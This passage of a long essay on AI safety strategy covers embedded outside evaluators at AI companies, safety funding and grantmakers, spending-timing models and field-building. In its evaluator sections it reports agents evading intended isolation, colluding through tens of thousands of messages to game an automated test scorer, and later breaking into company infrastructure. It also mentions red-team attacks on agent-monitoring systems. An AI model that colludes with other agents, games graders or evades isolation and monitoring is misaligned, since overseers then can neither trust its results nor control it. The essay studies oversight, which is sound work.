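The third premise, that new institutions take too long, needs qualifying because new arrangements can begin within weeks. In September, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring in evaluators with access similar to an employee's. METR had such access at Anthropic by 15 October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. But METR had worked with both companies since 2023, and Apollo had already done several studies with OpenAI, so their quick start is little evidence of how soon a group founded today could get such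 access.

### Six days inside OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much outsiders' findings depend on the terms of their access. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. These agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would mark a cybersecurity test that many of them could not pass honestly.

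OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. During their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They pointed out that the set was incomplete, so OpenAI invited them back for a third visit and gave them a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300 transcripts. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. The company provided AI tools worth roughly $400,000 and raised the investigators' usage limit tenfold over the three visits.

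At first, the three investigators were limited by access, and they could learn much more once they had more transcripts. Then they ran short of time. Three people working ten hours a day for six days would have about eight minutes for each of 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). They had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed.

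Under the agreement, OpenAI also restricted the investigation to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. That excluded earlier incidents during training, agents later breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the quality of the company's response. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. The investigators' private report included more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions apart from the omissions it pointed out.

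The investigation provides good evidence about what the agents did that week, but it cannot establish whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern or whether OpenAI has fixed the causes. Those two questions matter most for deciding whether OpenAI's next model is safe to train.

### Evaluators with desks

Until recently, companies often gave outsiders a nearly finished model to test shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing would not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and the danger depends partly on the company's monitoring and procedures. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. An embedded evaluator works inside the company during development and can examine all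 of this.

Anthropic gave METR the most extensive access described so far. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings. METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what was removed.

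Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. The company is creating three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval before they publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly dispute. METR is in the third tier, which has similar publishing rights and much broader access.

OpenAI instead gave each organisation a defined assignment. The table combines the terms Reuters reported with those in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

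| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access; no company veto over findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Lowest tier; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards | Six people for four months; two public reports |
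| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Sets its own priorities within that one run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six-week pilot on site; expects to publish |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; also plans to publish |

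Some safety researchers say OpenAI's scheme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She considered these serious gaps because staff can point out what an evaluator has missed. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they can discuss anything of substance.

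Apollo also cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may withhold material to protect its security or intellectual property, or when providing it is not technically feasible. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI agreed not to hide information merely because it was unfavourable.

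Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied to the critics that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson added that assessors can ask to talk to more employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that OpenAI expects to deepen the relationships over time. In what seems a fair assessment, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators and thinks the scheme may satisfy the White House accord that OpenAI signed in September, but not Altman's earlier promise of employee-level access.

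It is too early to judge whether embedding works, because OpenAI's scheme had been public for only about two weeks by the end of November and Apollo has not yet published either of its reports. Shorter visits have produced concrete results. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents, and a METR and Redwood team later did the same at OpenAI. METR says both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

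### Independence when the company can end the relationship

An evaluator who depends on a company for access has a reason to avoid upsetting it. METR was unusually open about this in its Hugging Face investigation. Its investigators worried that harsh treatment might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after a future incident, and they acknowledged that this worry influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions, but METR might have chosen a different emphasis if OpenAI had been legally required to give it access.

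METR reduces the pressure by refusing payment from AI companies. It also cannot accept donations that employees of the leading developers make or direct, though it uses the developers' models for free. Other evaluators have closer ties. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture directly to work as an embedded evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's assignment looked much like contract work for OpenAI, and cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

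Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends private access by arguing that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors and some is commercially valuable. The company therefore lets trusted outsiders see the evidence and publish their reasoning. These limits on publication are a good reason to have evaluators as well as published reports, but they do not explain why the company should choose the evaluators or decide what counts as a trade secret.

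Employees who talk to evaluators may also risk their jobs. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and feared the company would search their personal phones. Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, but employees who believe Balesni may stop volunteering information even if he is wrong.

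Company promises are another weak basis for a long-term plan. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its six-week delay in November shows that it can still slow down without the pledge. But Anthropic chose that delay itself, and outsiders who had relied on the pledge could not have enforced that pledge. Campos thought companies would be easier to influence than governments before 2030, but companies can also change their minds quickly.

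Outsiders have a few ways to get information without a developer's invitation. The European Commission can already demand access to the most advanced models. California has sued OpenAI and described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A court can order a company to hand over documents that it would not have shown an evaluator, though lawsuits often take years.

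### Whether safety staff speed up the companies

People who work inside a developer are also accused of helping it advance faster. Customers and regulators may accept a more powerful model if it seems safe, and some safety methods also make models more useful. Goodfire's assignment includes debugging OpenAI's training runs, which could prevent misbehaviour and also help OpenAI finish its next model sooner.

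Whether a safety engineer at a leading AI developer does more good than harm depends partly on how much their work speeds up AI. Suppose a year's delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, because researchers and governments would have longer to prepare. Bringing transformative AI forward by a week would then add about 0.1 points of risk, and by a month about 0.4. An engineer whose work removes 0.3 points would therefore reduce risk overall if it sped up AI by a week, but increase it if it sped up AI by a month. These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how much a real safety team speeds up AI or reduces risk.

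Someone who tests whether agents can evade monitoring probably speeds up AI less than someone who makes a model more reliable for customers, even if both work on a safety team. The company's position also matters, because speeding up the leader probably changes the date of transformative AI, while speeding up a company well behind its rivals may not.

Amodei responded to worries about speed by calling for a slower pace across the industry. Safety staff can also argue that somebody will run the most dangerous experiments anyway, and that it is better to have people present who will notice when those experiments go wrong. Events at OpenAI only partly support this argument, because employees did notice problems in May and June, but the tests continued. A safety researcher choosing between jobs should therefore ask what happened the last time someone on the team wanted to stop an experiment.

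The argument for accepting a job at a developer is also stronger on short timelines. With a year left, one employee can do little to speed up the company's growth, but may be present when it decides whether to deploy a system that can do all AI research. With 20 years left, the employee's effect on growth has longer to accumulate, and the employee may have left or the company may have lost its lead before that decision.

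### Compromises that outlast the people they were meant to please

Ord advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less willing to compromise their values to please those now in charge of companies and governments. For example, an evaluator might soften a report to keep its access to a leading company. That access might let the evaluator catch a fatal flaw if the company builds transformative AI in 2027, but it will be of little use if another company leads in 2035. Critics will still be able to quote the softened report then.

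The same applies to praise for a company's safety record, or to silence about a broken promise. New leaders may distrust people they associate with their former rivals, and the public may no longer believe evaluators who seemed too close to the industry. Ord also recommends paying less attention to daily news about which company is ahead. Under long timelines, the value of a friendship with the current leader depends on that company staying ahead.

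But relationships keep some of their value when another company takes the lead. Employees change companies and take their personal contacts with them. An evaluator can also use its method for testing monitoring systems, its contract template and its reputation for keeping secrets when it works with another developer. METR's earlier risk assessment covered agents inside four companies, and in *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR thanks Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access and more editorial independence than earlier evaluators had received. An organisation that works with several companies loses less if one of them falls behind or the relationship ends.

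### Access in weeks and trust over years

A company can provide computers, desks, transcripts and unreleased models within days if its leaders want to. Evaluators who already have the skills can then answer a narrow question in a few weeks, as METR and Redwood did when they attacked the companies' monitoring systems. Preparation shortens the work further. On 28 July METR published a description of the questions, access and publishing rights that an outside investigation of misbehaving AI would require, and its staff started work at OpenAI the next evening.

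Broad access has grown more gradually. METR gained its access rights at Anthropic after more than three years of model evaluations and several reviews of the company's risk reports. SecureBio is at an earlier stage: it published a pilot review of one chapter, is now reviewing that chapter's successor, and may get more access afterwards. A company has to learn that the evaluator will protect its secrets, which depends on the evaluator's security as well as its integrity. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and probed its systems, although it believes they got no sensitive information.

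Evaluators also need the trust of employees and the public, and earning it may require them to annoy the company. Employees are more likely to report a problem to someone who has protected sources before, and readers are more likely to believe a favourable finding from an evaluator that has also published unfavourable ones. A contract can't show that an evaluator will do these things, and it may be years before an incident tests whether it will.

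A new evaluation organisation founded at the end of 2026 is therefore unlikely to win employee-like access before the end of 2027. Its founders could contribute sooner by joining an evaluator that companies already admit. Greenblatt gained access to OpenAI this way, as a Redwood researcher under contract to METR. On a 2035 timeline, there is time to build several independent evaluators and to pass laws that give them access whether or not the company trusts them.

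## Money, grantmakers and labour bought from AI systems

Building independent evaluators takes both money and trust, and on short timelines money may be easier to find. Forethought argued in January 2026 that if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, the field will be short of people rather than money. New projects take time to grow and new researchers to train, so it would be hard to use tens of billions of dollars effectively before then.

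Rough arithmetic supports the claim. At $250,000 per worker, $10 billion would employ 40,000 people for a year. McAleese's count and growth rates imply a field of about 1,400 people in autumn 2026. Even if the true figure is twice as high, nobody could recruit and train another 37,000 in a year. The claim is less clear for sums closer to what the field spends now, because some good projects still lack money.

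### Where the money comes from

Most philanthropic money for AI safety comes through Coefficient Giving. Its main partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Luke Muehlhauser, who hires grantmakers at Coefficient Giving, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026) that he expected the organisation to direct about $1 billion from Good Ventures to AI work in 2026. In September it was on track to give $2 billion across all its causes, which include global health and farm animals, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). AI therefore accounts for about half of its giving.

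*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* guesses that Coefficient Giving supplies "way over 50%" of the field's philanthropic money. Nobody has published a reliable total, but the guess is consistent with other estimates. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker there, expected the field to receive somewhat more than $1 billion in 2026, and Good Ventures alone could provide nearly that much. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million across all causes.

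Much larger sums may follow from Anthropic's stock market debut, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, from November 2026, reports that the seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the debut price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that price, into a new public benefit fund. Many of its 5,300 employees may give too, and the company matches their gifts of shares.

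Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety, since the donors can support any cause. If the founders gave away a tenth of their $112 billion each year, and a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would get about $1.1 billion a year, roughly double its present funding. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that new AI wealth could produce $37 billion in donations a year across all causes, assuming donors spend 10% of it annually. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith he had basically no idea what would happen, because the donors are separate individuals.

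OpenAI's wealth has so far had less measurable effect on the field. The OpenAI Foundation lists "AI resilience", which includes technical ways to reduce AI's risks, as one of its three initial priorities. In October it announced $50 million for 163 American nonprofits, but that money supports community services, the arts and local journalism (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

The new money also arrives late for the shortest scenario. According to KSL, many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, which leaves them about eight months before the end of that year. On longer timelines donors have more time, but if AI progress stalls, Anthropic's share price could fall sharply before shareholders have given much away. A funder who expects long timelines therefore has some reason to sell AI shares early, even if the money stays unspent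 for years.

### Why good projects still lack money

The essayist Scott Alexander challenged Muehlhauser's claim that millions of dollars sit unused for lack of grantmakers. He named five organisations, including METR, Apollo and MATS, that he thought could each make good use of another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for which he has sometimes worked, hires people for a month or two to find and fill such funding gaps. Alexander saw no reason why Coefficient Giving could not do the same.

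Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular organisations but gave four reasons why a good one might still need money:

- It wants to depend less on Coefficient Giving, and money from other funders is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but less than Coefficient Giving expects from other grants.
- It found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and nobody has time to reassess every grantee every few months.
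- It is waiting for a review that nobody is free to do.

Only the last two are direct consequences of too few grantmakers. The second is a normal result of having to choose, and the first can make money from other donors unusually valuable. If an organisation refuses to take more than half its income from Coefficient Giving, and other donors give it $2 million, it can accept up to $2 million from Coefficient Giving and spend $4 million in total. One more dollar from another donor would let it accept another dollar from Coefficient Giving, raising its budget by two dollars.

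Some work is harder to fund because Coefficient Giving excludes whole groups of projects, which *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* attributes to concerns about its position. Hazell says more generally that funders can have firm preferences against projects their grantmakers would like to support. He did not find this a big problem himself, but he knows others who did. One of his readers complained that AI safety funders give far too little to campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence. Projects like these can lack money even while a billion dollars a year goes elsewhere, and they need a new donor with different limits rather than another grantmaker at the same funder.

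One reader of Muehlhauser's post pointed out that the legal and operational cost of giving money away rises with the number of grants, almost regardless of their size. Grants to individuals, grants abroad and grants with conditions take extra work. A funder could therefore spend more by making fewer, larger grants, such as the $36 million that Redwood Research received in November 2025, but new organisations can rarely use that much.

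### Thirty to sixty grantmakers

A grantmaker investigates possible projects and recommends which ones a funder should support. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people do this full-time for AI safety, or 70 to 90 if advisers and programme leaders count. Hazell calls this a low-confidence estimate that took him 20 minutes. At $1 billion a year in grants, each of the 30 to 60 would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million.

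Hazell spent about a third of his time on work other than reviewing applications, such as advising organisations and introducing people who might work together. Grantmakers also do "active grantmaking", in which they identify something the field lacks, design a project to supply it and find a founder. This takes far more time per dollar than reviewing applications. Coefficient Giving closed an open call for AI governance proposals partly to free staff for this work, although Muehlhauser would have preferred to do both. Hazell regularly saw grantmakers reject or delay proposals that were probably good enough, because nobody could assess them properly.

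The number of grantmakers has grown more slowly than funding might. By Hazell's count, Coefficient Giving's staff working on catastrophic risks grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, or 26% to 36% a year. If funding tripled in a year and staff grew by 36%, each person would have to direct 2.2 times as much money. Small teams can grow faster for a while. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving's technical safety team tripled. Zurek suspects that faster growth would lower quality, but says this is a guess.

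Another reader of Muehlhauser's post doubted that grantmakers were in short supply. With about 1,400 people in the field and 50 grantmakers, each grantmaker would cover only 28 people, or about three organisations of ordinary size, and many of those people work for companies or governments and need no grants. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that it was better to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could work on AI safety if funded. That is right in principle, but the size of the shortage then depends on how many such people active grantmaking can find.

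The evidence that active grantmaking works is mostly private. Hazell's best public example is MATS, which received $250,000 from Coefficient Giving in 2019, when it was a student side project. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now takes around 100 at a time. But the students already had the idea, so MATS is better evidence for funding people early than for having grantmakers invent projects and recruit founders. Muehlhauser reports strong success with the second approach, and Hazell says many of the most impressive cases are too sensitive to describe. Both have worked for the organisation whose record they praise, and Muehlhauser was advertising jobs there. A donor deciding whether to pay for more grantmakers would learn a lot from a list of the projects they started, including the failures.

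### Whether grantmakers need experience

Alexander had earlier asked Hazell why funders did not hire some of the many bright young people who wanted to work for them. Hazell answered that it was harder to find relatively senior people, with perhaps six or more years of work experience, who could manage others and plan a programme. Alexander thought funders should state this in job advertisements, to spare thousands of people a hopeless application.

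Muehlhauser partly disagreed with Hazell's answer. Specialist and senior posts often require years of experience, but he had hired four people during or soon after university who went on to direct large sums and contribute to strategy within 18 months. Hazell, who was one of them, later clarified that he did not think every grantmaker had to be senior. Both said that a team can take on only as many juniors as its managers have time to supervise. The same shortage of supervisors limits technical research, but the stakes of each grantmaking decision may be higher. Hazell notes that a busy manager cannot easily check a grantmaker's judgement about someone's character or plans, whereas a colleague can check a researcher's paper before publication.

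Outside advice favours experience. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that it is hard to get hired without both knowledge of AI safety and professional experience, and that there is no well-developed route into the job. Some critics also worry that people who fund policy work have rarely done advocacy themselves. A governance grantmaker, who had also entered grantmaking early, told Zurek that advocacy teaches less than one might expect, because campaigners seldom find out which of their actions worked. This is a poor defence of inexperience, because if campaigners cannot tell what works, people who only read their reports will probably find it even harder.

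In its spring 2026 hiring round, Coefficient Giving extended its deadline because it had too few applications, then told unsuccessful candidates that more than 1,500 people had applied. One of those candidates concluded that the shortage was imaginary. It could still be real if few applicants were suitable, but the organisation chose its high standard, and several readers thought it should hire people slightly below that standard instead of leaving money unspent.

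Muehlhauser defends the hiring standard for grantmakers mainly on the grounds that managers' time is scarce. Whether that is enough depends on how much money a manager would otherwise direct. Suppose a new grantmaker directs $30 million a year in grants that are 70% as good as usual, so they are worth $21 million of ordinary grants, and supervision takes a fifth of a manager's time. If the manager would otherwise direct $100 million a year, supervision displaces $20 million of grants and the hire adds only $1 million. If the manager would otherwise direct $50 million, the hire adds $11 million and is clearly worthwhile. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly over $100 million, which would make the case for a lower standard much stronger.

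Funders also lose more by waiting for a better candidate on a short timeline, because money left unspent for another year cannot help if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. In that case, funders could copy the Survival and Flourishing Fund by hiring people who already know the field to work for a month or two. These people can fill gaps in existing organisations but have little time to create new ones. With nine years left, funders could start newcomers on small grants and give the best of them larger budgets, as another reader suggested.

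### How fast to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a mathematical model of how quickly funders should spend their money. The model treats all funders as a single funder who divides the available money each year between saving, research and influence. "Research" includes knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. "Influence" means any control over how companies develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or laws.

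Let M be money, R research and I influence, and let X and Y be yearly spending on research and influence. With Cook's best guesses for the main parameters, the three quantities change as follows:

dM/dt = rM − X − Y

dR/dt = X^0.3 − 0.03R

dI/dt = c × Y^0.2 × I^0.3 − 0.25I

In the first equation, savings shrink with spending and grow at a rate r, which starts at 20% a year and falls towards 8.5%. In the other two, the small exponents on X and Y produce steep diminishing returns, so ten times as much research spending in a year only doubles the research it adds. Research loses about 3% of its value a year as AI changes. Influence loses half its value in under three years, because the companies that funders know may fall behind. The I^0.3 term is there because existing influence makes it easier to gain more. As more people compete to influence AI, the factor c falls and influence becomes more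 expensive.

Research and influence together determine "preparedness", and the user decides how well one can replace the other. The chance that AGI goes well rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve, like the logistic curve discussed earlier. The model then finds the spending plan that maximises

∫ Q(t) × p(t) × e^(−0.02t) dt,

where Q(t) is the chance of success if AGI arrives in year t and p(t) is how likely it is to arrive then. The last factor reduces the value of later success by about 2% a year, mainly because some other catastrophe might come first.

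The table gives the average share of its money that the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030. The paper's text gives inconsistent figures for two cases, so the table shows a range for those.

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium difficulty | Safety is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | About 25% | About 30% | About 35% |
| 2040 | About 18% | About 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | About 15% | About 10% | 5–9% |

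Every figure is above the 3% or less that Cook and Corlouer thought funders were spending. How the difficulty of safety affects the best spending rate depends on when the funder expects AGI. If safety is hard, a little preparation barely improves the odds, so a funder with decades left should save until it can afford enough preparation for further spending to improve them much faster. A funder that expects AGI around 2030 has no time to save and should spend quickly.

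Compared with spending 4% a year, the model's best plan raises the objective by 39% for a 2030 median and medium difficulty, but by less than 2% for a 2050 median if safety is hard. A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), found that a funder who had been nearly certain of medium timelines and switched to short ones would gain 40% by changing its plan, while a funder who switched the other way would gain 20%. On these figures, wrongly planning for a late date loses more than wrongly planning for an early one.

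### What the spending model assumes

The results rest on about 40 adjustable parameters. Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each, and sometimes only that. The starting sum is especially out of date. He assumed that about $4 billion was available for AI safety, based on $32 billion of wealth in the effective altruism community. More than half of that wealth belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed a few weeks later. The new Anthropic money could make the $4 billion estimate far too low. Under the model, funders should spend faster when they have more money, so the collapse was a reason to slow down and Anthropic's debut is a reason to speed up.

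More money also improves the outcome in the model, though less than proportionally. Ten percent more raises the discounted chance of success from 31.7% to 33.2%, and ten times as much raises it to 66.8%. Extra money may still help because the model has no grantmakers, so the funder can spend any amount immediately and loses only through diminishing returns. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that real funders seemed short of people to vet projects, and expected the shortage to ease as early grants built up the field. Their model keeps the exponents constant, so it cannot show that change.

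Diminishing returns this steep strongly favour steady spending over a late rush. If we ignore interest and decay, $10 million a year for ten years produces five times as much research as $100 million in a single year. Spending 35% of the Anthropic founders' $112 billion in one year would provide about $39 billion, roughly 39 times the field's current budget, but with the same diminishing returns it would produce only three times as much research as that budget does.

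In all the main results of *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, spending peaks after the most likely year for AGI. A reader in the paper's Effective Altruism Forum discussion asked whether this discredited the model. A late peak can make sense if the money grows faster than the yearly chance of AGI falls after that year, but this depends on the high growth rate the model assumes. The same reader thought the model's 2% annual risk of catastrophes unrelated to AI was too high. A lower figure would favour saving.

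Cook and Corlouer consider their treatment of outside research the model's biggest weakness, especially on long timelines. The model barely accounts for work that universities, companies and governments would do anyway. It also assumes that spending cannot delay AGI, so it underestimates the value of influence for a funder who hopes to delay it through new laws.

The model can include a "fire alarm", a period in which funders know that AGI is about to arrive and can spend their reserves. If they can spend 10% of their money over the last six months, the objective rises by 36%, and if they can spend 20% over a year, it rises by 56%. With an alarm, it is also better to spend faster beforehand. But hiring people within six months is hard, so a last-minute reserve would be useful mainly if it could buy something other than human labour.

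### Labour that money can buy quickly

AI labour could give funders more to spend money on. Forethought points out that once an AI system can do a job, a funder can employ as many equally skilled copies as it can afford, without having to find, interview or train them. The supply of labour that funders can buy would then grow much faster than the supply of people. This is one reason Forethought thinks funders might favour the 2035 scenario, in which people may have longer to use human-level AI.

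A small team can already spend a lot of money on AI labour. During the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave three outside investigators AI tools worth roughly $400,000 for six days' work, or about $22,000 per person per day. If 1,400 people used AI that heavily for 250 days a year, the annual cost would be nearly $8 billion. So the field might be able to spend billions even if timelines are short. But the investigation was an unusual task, and the investigators could not fully rely on the model's analysis. It is harder to tell how much of the work bought this way would be useful.

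In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they targeted, which are cases where a model pursues something its makers did not intend. The result is impressive, but the sample is small. Even if the true success rate on similar problems were 75%, a score of ten out of ten would happen about once in 18 attempts. A mitigated failure may also persist in part, and success on known failures does not show that the systems could find unnoticed ones.

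Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both papers. The team repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got similar results. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail. Authors may also judge a rival answer to their own question harshly, though they are among the few people who know the question well enough to spot a superficial answer.

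The two findings are compatible if AI is better at fixing a defined problem than at deciding what counts as a good answer to a vague one. A funder could then buy a lot of AI labour to fix known failures now, but would still need people to choose the problems and judge the results. That would fit what employers told MATS Research, which was that they need fewer juniors and more people with judgement.

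### What copies of a system cannot replace

Suppose a researcher spends 100 hours on each safety project, 80 on experiments and 20 on choosing the question and checking the answer. Working alone for 2,000 hours a year, she completes 20 projects. If AI does all the experiments, she completes 100. More copies of the AI wouldn't raise that number, because choosing questions and checking answers already takes all her time. To get 200 projects a year, a funder has to find a second researcher or make checking quicker.

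Checking an AI system's work is likely to take longer in safety research than in ordinary engineering, because the system may have unintended goals and a mistake or deliberate flaw could be hard to see. A participant in the discussion of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* therefore wanted people to work out how to verify an approach before handing it to AI. Another thought it unwise to delegate some subjects, such as how to hide information from AI systems, because people should trust AI systems doing research less than human researchers to act in good faith.

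Computing power may also become scarcer just when AI labour becomes most useful. A developer that can automate AI research has good reason to use its chips to improve its own models instead of selling access to outsiders. One reader of the same post argued that outsiders need only one of the several companies with plenty of computing power to keep selling models close to its best. That would not help if all of them kept their chips for their own models.

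Companies may also restrict their best models for safety reasons. A reader suggested in 2025 that this could happen once models became very useful for cyberattacks, and in April 2026 few governments had access to Anthropic's Mythos. If progress accelerates, a public model 90 days behind could be far less capable than the company's internal one, and money alone may not buy access to the internal model. The same reader wanted a trusted organisation to arrange early access for safety researchers in advance.

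### Too little time to use it

On the shortest timeline, Forethought expects only a short gap between the automation of AI research and superintelligence. Suppose a safety project needs six experiments in sequence, each lasting two weeks even with AI doing the work. A three-month gap leaves time for one such project, and a two-year gap leaves time for eight, each building on the last. In either case a funder can run many projects at once, but only if people have already chosen the questions, secured the computing power and agreed how to check the answers.

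Nesov argued in 2025 that AI systems could finish incomplete research. If so, money spent now on slow theoretical research could make later AI labour more productive. A commenter compared this with research on ageing, where AI may analyse the data quickly but somebody has to start collecting it years earlier. The closest equivalent in AI safety would be any record or experiment that takes a fixed amount of time.

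The main objection, argued by another commenter, is that if only months or a few years remain, distant theory takes time away from testing current models or working on policy. The commenter also suspected that theorists liked the argument for such theory because it justified their existing work. A funder with more money than it can spend may lose little by paying for this work, but researchers' time is still limited. Funding it makes most sense when the researchers would be much worse at anything more urgent.

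## How to build the field when the date is unknown

AI safety organisations can get more supervisors, strategists and policy staff by hiring experienced people from elsewhere or by training newcomers. Field-building includes both, along with the courses, events and student groups that first interest people in the subject. These efforts take anywhere from weeks to ten years to work. Nobody has measured most of these delays, so the times in the table are rough estimates.

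| Activity | Time before a recruit does useful work |
|---|---|
| Moving an experienced professional across | One to six months |
| Short work trial leading to a job | Days for the trial, plus the usual notice period |
| Fellowship | Six months to a year, counting selection |
| Incubator | One to two years |
| Doctorate | Four to six years, unless the research is useful in itself |
| University group | One to eight years |
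| School outreach | Five to ten years, occasionally under one |

### Professionals, trials and fellowships

Consulting firms could be a large source of experienced engineers, since some employ hundreds of thousands of people. The 2026 paper *How much technical talent is there?* lists machine learning consultancies around the world, estimates their research staff from LinkedIn profiles, and tests what they can do in a multi-day work trial. A trial like this can show within a week whether an engineer can carry out a difficult task, but it reveals much less about research judgement or whether someone used to a consultant's salary will stay.

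Trials also take up applicants' time. One applicant recorded spending 17.5 hours on forms, tests and interviews to win a place on the Astra fellowship in Berkeley (*2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, 2025). If 100 people went through the same process, they would spend 1,750 hours in total, about a year's work for one person. Programmes could save much of this time by accepting one another's test results.

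Newcomers who are unsure whether research suits them can find out before committing to a fellowship. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* lists a three-day hackathon, a 30-hour online project and a week-long bootcamp as earlier steps.

Fellowships are fast by the standards of education, but they barely fit the shortest timeline. MATS closed applications for its autumn 2026 fellowship on 7 June and ran it from 28 September to 4 December. After a 2024 programme, MATS found that 61% of scholars were working full-time on AI safety within five months. Those scholars had stayed on for an extension, so they probably did better than average. Even at that pace, someone who applied in June 2026 might not start a job until May 2027, less than eight months before the end of that year.

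An incubator takes longer, because its founders still have to raise money and hire afterwards. There is little evidence on results. Kidd reports that 10% of MATS's pre-2025 alumni founded AI safety organisations or teams, but some of them would have done so anyway. Marius Hobbhahn, who started Apollo Research, did MATS in early 2023 and says Apollo would not exist without it. He used the programme to develop a research agenda and find his first colleagues. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026, so better evidence may follow.

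### Students and schools

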